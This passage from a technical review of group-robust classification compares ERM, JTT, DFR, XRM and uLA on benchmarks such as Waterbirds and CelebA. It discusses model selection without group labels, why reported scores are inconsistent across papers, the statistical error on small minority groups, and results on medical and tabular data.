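Some well-known methods did little or no better than ERM. Mean worst-group accuracy across the 12 datasets was 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for JTT, 57.8% for CVaR and 52.9% for Learning from Failure. Group DRO with classes as its groups reached 64.5%. The two highest-scoring methods both retrain the classifier on balanced classes. Retraining on the training data scored 66.1%, and the class-balanced version of deep feature reweighting (DFR) scored 66.2%. On Waterbirds, the first scored 76.3% and DFR scored 89.0%, probably because DFR fits its last layer to the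 validation set and so benefits from the balanced backgrounds there.

Yang and colleagues then balanced the data either while the network learned its features or while it fitted the classifier on top. Balancing during classifier fitting gained 8.1 points over ERM under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance. Under attribute imbalance it gained nothing, while balancing during feature learning gained 1.1 points. Last-layer retraining therefore helps little with attribute imbalance.

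### Pseudo-groups for the validation set

A developer can infer groups for the validation examples, as XRM does, and select the model with the highest accuracy on its worst inferred group rather than its worst class. ERM ignores groups in training, so any difference in its score between selection methods comes from tuning. Pezeshki and colleagues report the following worst-group accuracies (%) for ERM, averaged over ten runs. MetaShift is the dataset of indoor cats and outdoor dogs.

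| Groups used for tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes only | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 | 64.2 |
| XRM's pseudo-groups | 66.4 | 58.6 | 69.1 | 64.7 | 71.7 |
| Human labels | 66.4 | 55.1 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 69.8 |

The means over all seven datasets are 58.3% with classes, 60.1% with pseudo-groups and 60.8% with human labels. On average, the pseudo-groups recover most of the modest benefit of human labels, but on CivilComments they lead to a worse choice than the classes do.

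A method called uLA, which Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, proposed, uses one identification model for both training and selection:

1. Pretrain a network on the training images without any labels, by self-supervised learning.
2. Freeze it and fit a linear classifier on top to predict the class. This is the identification model.
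3. Train a second network, starting from the same pretrained features, with an adjustment to its class scores.
4. Sort the validation examples into cells by their true class and the class that the identification model predicts. Keep the version of the second network with the best accuracy on its worst cell, or the best average over cells when there are many classes.

The adjustment in step 3 does the job that weights do in other methods. If $h(x)_y$ is the second network's score for class $y$ and $\hat y_{\text{id}}(x)$ is the identification model's prediction, training uses

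$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(h(x)_y + \eta \log \hat p(y \mid \hat y_{\text{id}}(x))\big),$$

where $\hat p$ comes from the training data and $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose 90% of the images that the identification model calls waterbirds really are waterbirds. With $\eta = 1$, the adjustment gives "waterbird" a head start of $\log 9$, or 2.2, on those images. To classify a landbird on water correctly in training, the network has to find enough evidence in the bird to overcome that head start. At test time the adjustment is gone and the evidence remains. Like any constant added to the scores, the adjustment matters less as the scores grow, so uLA needs a good rule for when to stop.

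With no group labels at any stage, uLA reached 86.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. A closely related method that tuned on group labels reached 90.5% and 88.1%. An earlier scheme, which used early-stopped networks to infer groups for validation, reached 78.5% and 78.9%. The CelebA result for uLA varied by nearly four points between runs. For Waterbirds, uLA used a network pretrained on ImageNet.

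The cells are useful only if the identification model keeps making mistakes that follow the spurious attribute. An ordinary supervised network may fit the whole training set, and Tsirigotis and colleagues explain that their criterion then becomes ordinary validation accuracy. They checked this on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10 in which 1% of the training images went against the spurious correlation. Across many settings, the criterion's correlation with group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82 with the self-supervised identification model and 0.69 with a supervised one.

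Like XRM, uLA cannot determine which of two features is spurious. If colour is the useful feature and the identification model relies on it, the cell of images it misclassifies contains those whose colour is misleading. Selecting models by their performance on that cell then favours models that ignore colour, and the developer could not detect this problem from the validation data.

No validation rule can help with a group that is absent from the validation set. Tsirigotis and colleagues trained on photographs of coloured objects that covered only half of the combinations of shape and colour, then tested on all of them. Group DRO, which was given every group label, scored 46.0%, slightly below ERM's 47.7%. uLA scored 80.5%, but Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute that gain to the self-supervised pretraining.

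### Disagreement between models

SELF uses disagreement between an early-stopped model and a fully trained one to choose examples for last-layer retraining. A developer could also use this disagreement for model selection, by checking accuracy on the validation examples where the two models differ.

Looking for disagreement between two models fails when they share the same bias. XRM's two networks are an extreme case, since each trains on the other's mistakes. On Waterbirds, Pezeshki and colleagues found that the networks almost always agreed, including on the minority images they both got wrong, so a search for disagreement would have found almost nothing. XRM instead compares predictions with the recorded class, so it is vulnerable to wrong class labels. Disagreement between models doesn't depend on the recorded class, but it also picks out images that are merely ambiguous.

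### Why published scores are hard to compare

The reported worst-group accuracy of plain ERM on Waterbirds varies by 28 points across papers, though it should be the most consistent result in this literature. It is 57.3% in Kumar's paper, 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues', 63.7% in Han and colleagues', 69.1% in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, 72.6% in Liu and colleagues' paper, 74.9% in Qiao and colleagues' and 85.5% in Youbi Idrissi and colleagues'. This range is wider than the gain reported for most methods. JTT's 86.7% is 14 points above the ERM result in its own paper, but only about one point above the highest ERM result listed here.

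Tuning accounts for some of the range, and papers do not always report it correctly. Tsirigotis and colleagues list ERM as a method without access to validation group labels, at 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, but Liu and colleagues obtained those figures by tuning with such labels.

Differences in how settings are searched can matter even more. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, JTT reached only 72.0% on Waterbirds when they selected models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, and 71.2% when they used no group labels. Missing group labels therefore cannot explain why it fell so far short of 86.7%. The search they list for image networks varied the learning rate and batch size but not the strength of the $L_2$ penalty, which Liu and colleagues tuned. Weighting depends heavily on regularisation, so this may explain much of the difference.

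The starting network also matters. Yang and colleagues pretrained vision transformers on image collections of different sizes, then trained each on Waterbirds by ERM, without group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 49.4% with 1.2 million pretraining images to 69.9% with 14 million and 82.7% with 3.6 billion. With the largest collection, JTT scored 81.2%, so it no longer had an advantage over ERM.

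LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness Is in the Details*, found that larger pretrained models generally improve worst-group accuracy, but only with suitable class balancing. As training continued, models balanced by resampling or upweighting could become no better than models trained without balancing. Discarding data to balance the classes worked better or worse depending on how the groups were spread across the classes. The ranking of these techniques can therefore change with model size and stopping time.

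Average accuracy can mean either the plain average over the test images or the average of the group accuracies weighted by each group's share of the training data. Liu and colleagues' ERM accuracies on the four Waterbirds groups (99.3%, 73.3%, 72.6% and 96.3%, in the order of the first table in this reference) give 85.9% under the first definition and 97.3% under the second. In a single column, Pezeshki and colleagues' main comparison lists ERM at 97.3% in a row copied from earlier work and at about 84% in rows they ran themselves.

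CivilComments has two sets of groups. Liu and colleagues evaluate models on the 16 overlapping groups, but they train group DRO on four, defined by class and whether the comment mentions any identity. Other papers, including LaBonte and colleagues' work on SELF, evaluate on the four. Pooling the identities can hide low accuracy on one of them. If a model is 60% accurate on 100 toxic comments about one identity and 90% accurate on 900 about the others, its accuracy on the pooled group is 87%. Scores around 80% on four groups and around 70% on 16 may therefore come from equally good models.

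Results copied from earlier papers can also be inconsistent. For CivilComments, Pezeshki and colleagues list previously published results of 69.5% for ERM and 64.3% for JTT, but Liu and colleagues' paper reports 57.4% and 69.3%. JTT is about five points worse than ERM in the first paper and about 12 points better in the second. The figures may come from different versions of the work.

### How much 133 images can show

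Even a perfectly matched comparison has to measure accuracy on a small group. The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land. For a model whose true accuracy on that group is 85%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{133}} \approx 0.031,$$

or about three points, and a 95% interval extends about six points either way. One image is worth 0.75 points. Two models tested on the same images share some of the luck, so their difference is more precise than this suggests, but not precise enough. If they disagree about 13 of the 133 images, a split of seven to six in one model's favour produces a lead of almost a point.

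| Set | Images in the rare group | Standard error at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds test set, waterbirds on land | 642 | 1.4 points |
| CelebA validation set, blond men | 182 | 2.6 points |
| Waterbirds validation set, waterbirds on land | 133 | 3.1 points |
| Half of that validation set | about 66 | 4.4 points |
| Waterbirds validation set, if it were as skewed as the training set | about 14 | 9.5 points |

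Many claimed improvements are smaller than these errors. ProME's lead over group-robust sample reweighting on Waterbirds, 93.1% against 92.9%, amounts to about one test image. Averaging over random seeds doesn't reduce this error, because every run uses the same test images. Running several seeds does reveal a second source of variation, the differences between training runs, which can be just as large. ERM's score of 69.1% in Yang and colleagues' benchmark has a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three seeds.

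Tuning makes the effect of noise worse because it picks the highest of many noisy scores. If 16 settings were equally good and their errors on the 133 images were independent, the best would look about 5.5 points better than it was. Real errors are correlated across settings, so the exaggeration is usually smaller. Qiao and colleagues' separate target set avoids one form of this exaggeration, but leaves only about 66 waterbirds on land for selection.

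A developer would need about 1,275 examples from the rare group to reduce the standard error to one percentage point. At the group proportions in the Waterbirds training set, that means labelling a random sample of roughly 109,000 images. Searching for minority examples would take far less work, if the developer knows what to look for.

### Evidence from medical and tabular data

The usual benchmarks contain strong correlations that researchers built in or chose because ERM fails on them. Results on four medical datasets in Yang and colleagues' benchmark are more varied. In MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the task is to predict whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, and groups are defined by race, gender and class. In MIMICNotes, the task is to use clinical notes from the first 48 hours in hospital to predict whether a patient will die, and the attribute is gender. The table gives worst-group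 accuracy (%) without group labels.

| Method | MIMIC-CXR | MIMICNotes | CheXpert | CXRMultisite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.6 | 80.4 | 41.7 | 50.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 62.2 | 84.0 | 13.7 | 50.1 |
| JTT | 64.9 | 83.8 | 60.4 | 57.9 |
| Class reweighting | 67.0 | 84.0 | 73.7 | 61.4 |
| Classifier retrained on balanced classes | 68.1 | 83.4 | 74.6 | 61.8 |

Class balancing accounts for nearly all of the improvement here. On CheXpert it gains more than 30 points, and JTT gains about 19. On MIMIC-CXR, where the classes are fairly even and the groups differ mainly in size, all four alternatives score below ERM. This agrees with Pfohl and colleagues' 2021 comparison on hospital records, where ERM was also hard to beat.

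Neural networks may also be the wrong baseline for tabular data. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows on Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) compared methods for robust and fair learning with models that combine many decision trees, using more than 340,000 configurations on eight datasets. The tree-based models performed well on the worst subgroups, even compared with methods designed for that purpose. They also needed less computation to train and were less sensitive to their settings, which is a considerable advantage for a developer who has no group labels for tuning.

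Most published tests supply enough minority examples for tuning. Delzer and Bender (April 2026) removed that advantage in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used small synthetic and real image datasets in which the spurious correlation was extremely strong and persisted in the validation data. Each dataset had two versions, one with the misleading feature spread symmetrically across the classes and one without that symmetry.

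They compared group DRO and DFR with three methods based on explanations of a model's decisions. One of the three, counterfactual knowledge distillation, alters images just enough to change the model's prediction and adds the altered images to the training data. It is the only one of the five methods that doesn't need group labels. They ran each of the others with the true labels and again with labels from an automatic tool that clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind the model's predictions.

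The explanation-based methods generally did better than group DRO and DFR, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. Bender also led the 2023 paper that introduced that method, so a test by another team would be valuable. Group DRO may have been somewhat disadvantaged because the researchers applied it to an already biased model instead of using it from the start of training. The automatic tool struggled with complex features and very small groups, where a developer would most need it.

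Delzer and Bender also found that model selection and tuning became unreliable, even for methods that had the true group labels, because the validation sets contained so few minority examples. With 14 minority images in a validation set, the standard error of the minority group's accuracy is nearly ten points even when the labels are correct.
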